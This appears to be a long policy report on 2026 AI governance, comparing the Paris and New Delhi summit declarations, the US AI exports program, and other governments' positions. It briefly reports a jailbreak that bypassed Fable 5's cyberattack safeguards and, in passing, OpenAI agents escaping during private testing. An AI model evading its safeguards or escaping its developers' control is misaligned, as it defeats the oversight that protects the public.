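The Trump administration was in office for both the Paris and New Delhi summits but signed only the New Delhi declaration, so the differences between the two texts are the best available evidence of why. The Paris signatories called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025). The New Delhi signatories kept two of those seven adjectives, "secure" and "trustworthy", added "robust", and used "open" only in "open-source".

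| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International governance | A stated priority | Not mentioned |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start both | Not mentioned |
| Inclusion | In the title | Not mentioned |
| Sustainability | In the title, with support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Energy-efficient AI systems |
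| National independence | Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | "National sovereignty" and "national laws" |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The New Delhi declaration omits the language that reportedly put the Americans off in Paris. The signatories still call for international cooperation, but they pair it with "multistakeholder engagement", which means involving companies and other groups as well as governments. They give the UN no role.

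The passage on energy comes closest to the climate policy that Kratsios criticised in his speech. The signatories acknowledge AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and stress the importance of efficient systems. They do not mention emissions or climate change, and a company interested only in lowering its electricity bill could agree with the passage.

### Why Washington could sign

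The United States does not appear to have published its reasons for signing, so any explanation has to rest on the declaration's text and the circumstances.

The declaration is not binding, and the United States probably would not have signed it otherwise. That cannot be the only reason it signed, though, because the same administration refused to sign the Paris statement, which was not binding either.

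The declaration's wording explains more of the difference. MeriTalk, a news site about technology in the US government, noted that the emphasis on industry-led measures and innovation fitted the administration's positions. It compared the declaration with Kratsios's support for sector-specific rules, but the match is loose because the declaration does not mention such rules. His other positions match more closely. He wanted faster adoption of AI, and the signatories praise "wide-scale adoption". He announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, and they recognise the importance of industry-led measures. He defended national self-determination, and they promise to respect national sovereignty. The declaration also favours open models and training in AI skills, both of which the administration's AI Action Plan promotes.

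All this shows that the text suited Washington, but not that Washington wrote it. India had its own reasons for a declaration about adoption and development, and it may also have decided on its own to remove words it expected the Americans to reject.

The third explanation is that the United States wanted closer relations with India. On the day Kratsios spoke, the two governments released their joint statement on AI and India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains. Nolan called India's joining a sign of "significant warming" after a period of friction over its purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign the host's main document then would have been awkward, especially when India was trying to set a record and China was signing. This evidence is circumstantial, and the United States had refused to sign in France, which was also an ally.

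Both the wording and the host changed between Paris and New Delhi, so it is impossible to tell from these two summits how much each change mattered. The two explanations are compatible. The United States would probably have found the Paris text hard to sign wherever the summit was held, and it had little reason to offend India by refusing a text that contained nothing it was known to oppose.

On this account, the signature is consistent with Kratsios's rejection of "bureaucracies and centralized control", since the declaration creates neither. It is harder to reconcile with his scorn for "purely symbolic" efforts.

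The signature also supports the Brookings researchers' view that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation, because it rules out the strictest reading of Kratsios's speech, that the United States would refuse any joint text on AI with a large group of countries. However, the United States was not part of the Trusted AI Commons, which is also voluntary and would involve only helping to share testing tools. It may not have decided by February, but endorsing a text that "recognizes" the project is much weaker evidence of openness than joining it would have been.

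### What the companies promised

On 19 February, two days before the declaration came out, India announced a separate set of pledges by AI developers, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

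The companies committed to publishing anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI, to help governments and researchers understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also committed to improving how they test their systems in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect, particularly in the Global South.

Both commitments could be useful. Economists have had to guess at much of what people do with AI at work, and the developers hold the best data. But each company can choose which figures to publish, and a company that found its product was replacing workers would have some reason to present the figures favorably. DGA Group interpreted the language commitment to mean that safety testing should also cover many languages. That would matter because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer hardly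 tested.

The New Delhi pledges are much narrower than those companies made in Seoul in 2024, when 16 developers, and later 20, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Sunil Abraham's summary, those developers promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to test models before and after release, and not to deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The New Delhi commitments did not cancel those promises, but they added nothing on dangerous capabilities.

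At the press briefing, a journalist asked Vaishnaw how he would stop the commitments and the declaration from remaining "on paper". He replied that the week had produced "real MOUs" (memoranda of understanding) and many collaborations, and that getting all the big AI companies to agree on the same stage was a major achievement. He did not describe any way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

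### How others judged the outcome

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told AFP that its wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. She was right that the range of signatories suggests the declaration requires little. It is weaker evidence of the industry's influence, since China, Cuba and the EU also signed, and they are unlikely to have done so mainly to please American AI companies.

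Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive. "The most important thing is that there are any commitments at all", he told AFP, and he hoped governments would build on them to reach binding ones. AFP presented this as a comment on the declaration, but Nolan quoted a nearly identical remark as being about the companies' pledges. Nolan's version makes more sense because the declaration contains hardly any commitments, so Russell may not have been praising the declaration.

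Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, complained to Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The declaration mentions none of the three, and neither company commitment is mainly about them.

Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges were no substitute for enforceable rules. It was concerned about harms that governments themselves can cause with AI, through predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). A stricter agreement that covered only frontier models would not address this concern, which differs from Brakel's.

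Others thought the critics were asking too much of a summit. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found "important gaps" in the declaration, including no enforceable safety standards and no mechanism to deal with bias, misuse of surveillance or lost jobs. But it argued that the earlier summits had not been set up to produce binding standards either, and had mattered for practical results such as Britain's AI Safety Institute. That is a fair defence of India, but it does not explain why the signatories in New Delhi said so much less about risk than those at Bletchley Park, whose declaration was also voluntary.

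Singh and colleagues saw the breadth of support as an achievement in itself, because it showed that a country from the Global South could set the terms of a major AI discussion. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* called the cautious phrasing "a retreat from even modest collective ambition" and warned that the new charters and platforms could duplicate existing ones. Both judgements can be right, because India probably could not have persuaded 90 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a text with firm commitments.

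*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) criticises the declaration by comparing it with recent trade agreements. The declaration's signatories praised open-source AI and shared resources but promised nothing specific. In trade deals, including US deals with India and Indonesia, governments accepted obligations on the free flow of data and the protection of trade secrets. The paper concludes that these terms favoured the largest AI companies. The comparison suggests that governments can make firm commitments about digital technology when they think it worthwhile, and that they chose not to in New Delhi.

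### What the platforms have produced

Of the initiatives that the signatories noted and recognised, the Global AI Impact Commons has the most practical results. It opened at the summit as a public website of case studies, each listing a project's results, its partners, and the money and staff it needed in a standard format. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that courts in Africa are now piloting. Singh and colleagues thought such details could help governments copy what works, but warned that the site would become just an archive without permanent funding and staff. They also recommended adding failed projects, since officials cannot judge the odds of success well from successes alone.

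The Trusted AI Commons, the only initiative in the declaration's passage on security, has been slower. It had not opened to the public when DGA Group wrote its account in late February. The OECD (2026) invited developers to submit open-source tools for the "forthcoming" Commons by 31 March. Later in the year, the co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that works through the OECD, listed contributing to the Commons among their activities, according to an OECD (2026) summary of their meeting. These are signs of preparation, not evidence that any government has used the Commons to test an AI system.

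The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* described several of the summit's initiatives as still in early stages. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. DGA Group expects governments and companies to try to show progress on the Commons, the Charter and the company pledges by then, although the declaration does not require them to report any.

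## What did the United States offer other countries instead?

Instead of shared rules, the Trump administration offered to sell other countries American AI and help them pay for it. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a country could gain control over its AI by buying the best components now, while its domestic companies developed their own. American companies could put up large, independent infrastructure for their customers, he said: "They build it; it's yours." The limits of that promise became clearer in June 2026, when Washington barred foreigners from using two of the most capable American models.

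### How a sale works

The main scheme is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025 and the Commerce Department runs. The department invites groups of companies, called consortia, to assemble complete packages of AI technology for the companies to sell abroad, and it promotes the packages it approves to foreign buyers.

Commerce set out the rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package must cover five layers: chips and other hardware, including cloud services; systems for preparing data; AI models; security; and applications in areas such as health care or farming. Power supply is optional, although Kratsios had listed it among the costs that make AI hard for poor countries to afford. An American company must lead the consortium. Normally, at least 51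 per cent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. Consortia cannot include companies controlled from China or another "country of concern".

If Kenya wanted AI systems for its public hospitals, an American cloud company might team up with a chip maker, a model developer and a medical software firm, and apply to the US Commerce Department. If the department approved the package, American officials could present it to the Kenyan health ministry as part of what the department calls a "menu". The ministry would then negotiate with the companies as it would with any supplier. The department can speed up its export licence review and refer the companies to US agencies that lend money or insure deals. But it does not promise a licence or a loan, and each lending agency applies its own standards. Kenya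 or the companies would have to finance the deal, perhaps with an American loan.

What Kenya would own depends on the contract. The Commerce Department asks each consortium to explain who will build, own and operate the package, and a consortium may offer it as a cloud service. The call for proposals does not require the buyer to own the data centre, the chips or the model. A deal would qualify whether Kenya owned the system or rented it from the American companies that built it.

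Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected. Officials also worried they had too few staff for the work. Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable had implied for the last applications.

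By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). One of the 33 packages came from the software company Salesforce. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), it runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and its platform for AI agents, so a customer would probably subscribe to a service rather than acquire a system. A second phase, for companies that want support for a single deal without offering all five layers, was due to open on 30 November.

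Including a package in the program does not guarantee a sale, and it may not change what anyone buys. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the administration could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Commerce partly anticipated this by saying that a package would have a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and, for example, Chinese technology. But it also said that it could approve packages for any foreign market and would not score them against one another. The number of applications shows that companies want the government's help, but gives little indication of whether that help will change foreign buyers' choices.

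Rich governments can also deal with Washington directly. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a partnership with Qatar that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Kratsios said he wanted his new announcements in New Delhi to help countries that, unlike Qatar, have trouble paying.

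### The schemes announced in New Delhi

Kratsios announced the National Champions Initiative to address a fear that buying American AI would put a country's own AI companies out of business. He said no country should have to choose between American AI and its own companies, and the White House said the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading companies in the American AI packages.

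Under the rules that Commerce published in April, a foreign company can join a consortium, but it can supply the AI models or the largest share of the hardware only "in exceptional cases", when the Secretary of Commerce decides that this serves the American national interest. Even then, the exception applies only in the company's home country. An Indian developer could therefore provide the model for a package sold in India, but not for the same package sold in Kenya. The scheme may help national champions survive at home, but it doesn't help them compete with American developers abroad. It is unclear whether any of the first 33 packages includes a national champion.

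The Tech Corps, which the White House calls the U.S. Tech Prosperity Corps, is a new part of the Peace Corps, the American government's overseas volunteer agency. Volunteers with technical skills would help countries use AI in public services such as schools and clinics. Many poor countries lack these skills, as Kratsios said. He offered the volunteers to "import partners", meaning countries that buy American AI. Guterres attached no such condition to the help he proposed through a Global Fund.

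The finance comes from several agencies, but the administration has given two different lists of them. Kratsios named the International Development Finance Corporation, the Export-Import Bank, the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, plus a new fund at the World Bank. The White House summary includes the first two and the World Bank fund, but lists the State Department and the Small Business Administration in place of the others. The difference matters a little to buyers, since the Small Business Administration exists to support small American firms. The Export-Import Bank also exists to help American companies, in its case to sell abroad, for example by lending to their foreign customers. Such a loan makes it easier for a customer to buy an American data centre, but the customer still has to repay it.

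The fourth scheme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, could be very useful to a foreign government. If its standards let different companies' agents work together, a tax office could replace one company's agent with another's without rebuilding the systems connected to it.

In February, neither Kratsios nor the White House gave a budget, a volunteer total or a deadline for any of these schemes, so there is no official target to measure them against.

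The United States also hopes to spread its rules along with its products. Kratsios told the summit that the United States was not "imposing global standards", but CyberScoop reported that the order that created the exports programme calls for American "standards, and governance models" to be adopted worldwide. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce who was with Kratsios in New Delhi, said in an International Trade Administration press release that he wanted global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". For example, the Commerce Department asks each consortium which American or comparable cybersecurity standards its package would meet.

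Countries that accept the American package would be following rules they had no part in writing, whereas many of them could at least speak at the UN's Global Dialogue. Kratsios can fairly answer that a customer who dislikes the standards can buy elsewhere, but couldn't opt out of a binding law that way.

### India and Pax Silica

Kratsios made his offer to every delegation at the summit. The United States also issued a joint statement with India on 20 February, promising an entrepreneur-friendly approach to AI. Kratsios had said in his speech that he hoped the pursuit of AI sovereignty would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy", and the statement was an early result.

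India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that try to secure the supplies for making advanced chips among themselves. No single country has all the minerals, chemicals, specialised machines and factories required, and China dominates the processing of several of the minerals. Nolan reported that Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were already members.

In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States and India were trying to "build that AI stack together". Countries could develop national champions in some parts of the stack, he said, but "the frontier models are clearly American models", according to IANS's *US sees India as 'extraordinary' AI partner, says Howard Lutnick* (2026). He added that each country could decide whether to use frontier models or open-weight ones. Lutnick's plan would thus give India a role in building the stack, but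 not in developing frontier models, where the United States most wants to stay ahead.

Pax Silica held its second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, where the hosts announced new initiatives to expand it (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Helberg, the under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity there. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said that more than 20 countries supported the initiative, which he said promotes regulation that favours innovation. According to Prokerala, he called global governance of AI through the UN or China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation a "myth".

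The declaration is itself a mild form of what Landau was dismissing, because more than 20 governments agreed on how to approach AI regulation, though here Washington chose the partners and the message. In August, the State Department followed up with a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

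At the summit, Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty", saying a country was sovereign if it could "contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs" together with trusted partners. He argued against "digital sovereignty", by which he meant trying to build and control every layer of the stack at home.

This definition of innovation sovereignty suits some members much better than others. Japan and South Korea have plenty of it because they make chips and materials the whole industry needs. A country that mostly buys AI would have very little, although it may have the most reason to worry about its suppliers. A country could also contribute to a breakthrough and still lose access to the result. The Indian delegation raised that worry on the sidelines of the summit because it was happening at the time.

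### The order against Anthropic's models

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, had warned about this in New Delhi. He argued that every government and hospital that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", and should not depend on a foreign supplier that could withdraw the service at any moment. Mensch had a commercial reason to argue this, because Mistral sells an alternative to American AI, but events supported his argument less than four months later.

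On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls.

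Anthropic switched the models off for everybody to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. The government had not told it to go that far. Americans lost access too, while Anthropic's older models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish who their users were.

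The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass the safeguards that stop it from helping with things like cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had identified the risk. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

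Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. The government may have had other motives, because its relations with the company had broken down earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But the way the dispute ended suggests that security was at least a large part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, on terms that did not concern surveillance or weapons. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government,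 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The controls lasted only 18 days, but a hospital abroad that had built a system on Fable 5 would have had to replace the model within hours, without knowing why or for how long.

### India's assurance

India asked about this "kill switch" at the Pax Silica summit, while the controls were still in force. S. Krishnan of India's technology ministry said afterwards that American officials had told India it would not lose access to technology it had already received. "I think that was an assurance," he added (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

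This is weaker than a guarantee. It is one side's account of a conversation, and Krishnan sounded unsure how to describe it. It covers only technology that India already has. Krishnan said the Americans were considering reviewing models before their release, which might make sudden withdrawals less likely. But Washington could use such a review to keep a new model from foreign customers without breaking its word.

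The assurance also does not change American law. Under the Federal Register documents on the exports programme, every package must comply with US export controls and rules on who may use the technology. Export controls can apply even after a sale. The licence requirement for Fable and Mythos had covered "in-country transfer", so it could have applied if one company in India wanted to pass the models to another.

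### How much of it is "yours"?

Kratsios's promise is most accurate for hardware and least accurate for the models that run on it. The table shows roughly what would happen if the United States stopped supplying a country.

| What the country has | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre that it owns | The building and the chips already installed | New chips, and probably repairs and software updates |
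| An open-weight American model that it has downloaded | A working copy of the model | The developer's support, and perhaps newer versions |
| A subscription to a closed American model | Its own data, if it stores them at home | The model, immediately |

Kratsios also promised that American security technology would help countries keep sensitive data within their borders. But a country that kept full control of its patients' records could still lose access to the AI model it used to analyze them.

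In November 2026, the United States made it harder for some countries to own data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The bureau considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. A company headquartered in the United States is exempt if it meets certain reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can.

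The bureau has a sensible reason for the exception, since it can supervise American companies more easily than foreign ones. But the easiest data centre to build in Brazil is now one that Americans own, which is close to the reverse of "They build it; it's yours". In the same rule, the bureau formally rescinded the Biden administration's diffusion framework. Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit that the framework's repeal proved Washington no longer sorted its partners into tiers.

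The American side has a case. The June order was about a security problem in one company's models, and Washington did not use it to punish any particular country. The order ended quickly, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Any foreign supplier, including Mistral or a Chinese company, could receive a similar order from its own government. A buyer could avoid this risk entirely only by making everything at home, which Kratsios rightly called unrealistic.

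Still, the order showed that the American government could cut off foreign users of a leading model in an afternoon without giving a reason. Before June, cautious governments could only suppose that this might happen.

### Competing ideas of AI sovereignty

People in this debate disagree about how much dependence on the United States is safe. Few of them think an ordinary country can build the whole AI stack alone.

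Kratsios treated delay as the greater danger, warning that countries that tried to build everything first would fall behind. He defined real sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. This is a serious argument for a country with few doctors or teachers, where a good AI system might help people now and a home-grown one might be years away. It is less persuasive for a defence ministry or an electricity grid, where a sudden interruption could do more harm than starting later.

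Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels agree that full self-sufficiency is out of reach for most countries. They recommend "managed interdependence". In Brookings' summary, a government first identifies the foreign suppliers that each layer of its AI depends on and decides which of these dependencies it can realistically address. It then buys from several suppliers and uses standards and procurement rules to ensure their products work together. The researchers praised India for using its existing digital public services to bring AI to speakers of 22 languages without trying to build a completely independent AI stack.

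The Brookings researchers welcomed Kratsios's attention to sovereignty and his willingness to adapt American technology to local needs. But buying a complete package from one consortium fits poorly with their advice to diversify. Buying all five layers together is convenient, but it also means that one dispute with Washington could affect all five. A buyer could reduce this risk by taking only some layers, which Commerce allows, and getting the rest elsewhere. Using several American suppliers would not protect the buyer from an order that applied to all of them, so at least one supplier would have to be outside the United States.

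Others want countries to have AI that nobody abroad can switch off. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Nolan he had seen "real hunger" at the summit for AI that was open-source, sovereign and adapted to local cultures. Yoshua Bengio told her that a country could rely on a trustworthy partner, but should be "preparing Plan B" if it had reason for doubt. Nolan reported that Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland had given many Europeans reason to doubt the United States.

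Open-weight models are the most practical backup. A government can run one on its own computers, train it further in a local language and keep it for as long as it likes. But few of them can compete with the best closed models, and running them still takes advanced chips, most of which are American designs. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Hugging Face used one in July while defending itself against OpenAI's agents. The Commerce Department does not allow Chinese models in its export packages, so a country that wants American support and a Chinese model as a backup would have to arrange the backup separately.

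A weaker model can still serve as a backup. A hospital could use the best American model every day and keep a weaker open one installed and tested for emergencies. In June, it would then have had 18 days of poorer service instead of an interruption. Keeping the backup ready costs money that a poor country may decide is better spent on nurses. The June order makes that expense easier to justify, especially for services that cannot stop.

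## Where did other governments and the AI companies stand?

Few other large governments agreed with Kratsios that AI governance should be purely national. Most wanted some shared procedure, whether through the UN, the G20 or a group of willing countries, but disagreed about how firm it should be. The heads of the leading American AI companies also asked for more international oversight than their government would accept.

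### India

In New Delhi, Modi presented his principles for AI under the name MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". IAPS quoted the principle on national sovereignty, "Data belongs to those who generate it", and interpreted India's position as a call to build its own AI capability from the ground up. Modi also promoted India as a source of affordable technology for a diverse public, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

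India moved closer to Washington the same week by joining Pax Silica, and it attended the group's second summit on 25 June. On 7 July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the Global Dialogue in Geneva that such a dialogue had to take place at the UN, which he called the world's foremost platform for building consensus (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)).

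The minister called the Dialogue "not merely a forum" but "a deciding forum", according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). The General Assembly, however, gave the Dialogue no power to decide anything. He also said that the New Delhi summit had reflected India's principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. The summit's declaration never mentions human rights, so he must have meant the wider discussions.

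India can hold both positions because its main request in Geneva was for help with "glaring capacity gaps" in developing countries, and American companies and the UN can each provide some of it. India also had good commercial reasons not to annoy Washington. Google has committed $15 billion over five years to an AI hub there and Microsoft $17.5 billion over four years to cloud and AI infrastructure, while the Indian government set aside $1.1 billion for start-ups in AI and other advanced technology. The two positions would conflict if the UN talks produced rules that restricted American products. So far India has not had to choose, and its name was not on either of the statements about controlling frontier AI that other governments published in September and November.

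### China

Kratsios's speech gave China a chance to present itself as the defender of the UN, but China made little use of it in New Delhi. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), a report for TIME, described China as "all but absent". Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation that was smaller than the one in Paris and announced less. This was probably partly because the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. China and India are also strategic rivals. IAPS also mentioned earlier reports that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion.

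Chen called for deeper cooperation on global AI governance and praised open-source AI. He did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. China wanted Shanghai to host the organisation, which would presumably give Beijing more influence over it than it has at the UN. China nonetheless signed the New Delhi Declaration, as it had the Paris statement.

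China has been more vocal at the UN. In September 2025, its vice foreign minister asked for the UN to play a central role in governing AI. A year later, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for more international solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, according to a Chinese-language report by the state news agency Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The NYU Center on International Cooperation described the American and Chinese statements at that meeting as taking opposite positions.

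China supports AI governance in general but has not backed other countries' proposals for controlling the most capable models. Like India, it did not join the September and November statements. France had invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to address the Security Council, Roytburg reported, but none of the four outside speakers came from a Chinese company. China may prefer the UN because China has a veto in the Security Council and many allies in the General Assembly, whereas Western governments wrote most of the other texts. It may also be reluctant to accept limits while it is behind the United States in AI. Its public statements are too general to show which reason matters more.

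### The European Union and its AI Act

The EU already has a binding AI law, the AI Act, which covers 27 countries. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They bind any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and fines can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

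The law affects what the EU wants from other countries. European developers already have to follow it, so they would lose little if other countries adopted similar rules, and would gain if foreign competitors faced similar costs. Shared testing methods would also make the Act easier to enforce. The EU has much less power over a model that a company is still testing privately in California, as OpenAI was when its agents escaped in July 2026, so a European law cannot deal with that danger alone.

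In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models and for countries to consider a new international institution. She was asking other governments to move towards what the EU has already done. American officials dislike the European approach because most of the companies it affects are American.

### France

France wants international rules and its own AI industry. In New Delhi, Macron praised India for developing small language models that run on smartphones, and said India and Europe "chose independence, and both were right". He told the UN General Assembly in September that countries must "build the capacity to audit these models" and not depend on a few private companies, Xinhua reported. In the same speech, he said France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier AI.

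France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to call the meeting on 23 September, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose legal duties on every UN member. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so France could start a discussion there but could not get a binding rule if Washington opposed it.

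Macron then gathered a smaller group. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a new declaration in Paris, according to the text and list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. This text is much more specific than the one that the United States had refused to sign in Paris in 2025:

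- Governments, researchers and developers will work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and build ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting serious risks.
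- The signatories will share information about serious incidents, and explore whether they need a new mechanism for it.

The declaration is voluntary. Its signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards and would oversee them. The declaration gives no international body any power. In this respect, it is closer to Kratsios's idea of local governance than its title suggests.

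According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limit on risk, so two developers could follow it while disagreeing about which models are too dangerous to release.

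### The United Kingdom

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025. In 2026 Britain signed a new declaration in Paris without the United States. The declaration covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, much as the British had wanted. Britain's decision to sign without the United States makes its stated reason for the earlier refusal more believable than the suspicion that it was following Washington, but the evidence is not conclusive because Britain had changed its prime minister in the meantime.

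Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of the country's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted countries to agree on common global principles and standards to ensure transparency and safe development, according to the Danish news report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). He offered Britain as an honest broker, describing it as America's closest ally, with deep ties to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder*).

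Burnham's plan has an advantage over Macron's because the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the result. As of late November, the plan had little detail. When a member of Parliament asked whether the presidency would cover the security of AI models and AI-assisted cyberattacks, a Foreign Office minister promised cooperation on "both opportunities and risks" and said that full priorities would follow the G20 summit in Miami (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On 30 November, Burnham said that countries must urgently agree on one core principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Almost any government could agree to that, but it would be difficult to decide what counts as control and who checks.

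### A coalition of middle powers?

Middle powers, such as Canada, Germany and Australia, are capable states outside the rivalry between the United States and China. Perrigo found that many of their delegates in New Delhi feared depending on American technology. Some people hope that these countries could shape AI governance by acting together.

The most developed attempt so far came from Finland and Norway. On 21 September they published a statement signed by von der Leyen and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The countries included Canada, Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, which is not on the list for the New Delhi Declaration. France, Britain and Japan were missing from the statement's published list, although all three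 signed in Paris seven weeks later.

The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

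Roytburg described the statement as a call for binding safety measures, which is somewhat stronger than the text. The leaders didn't say who would make the testing mandatory, and they called only for exploring an institution, not founding one. Still, an institution that helps verify compliance goes well beyond anything in the New Delhi Declaration, and Kratsios had ruled out that kind of body.

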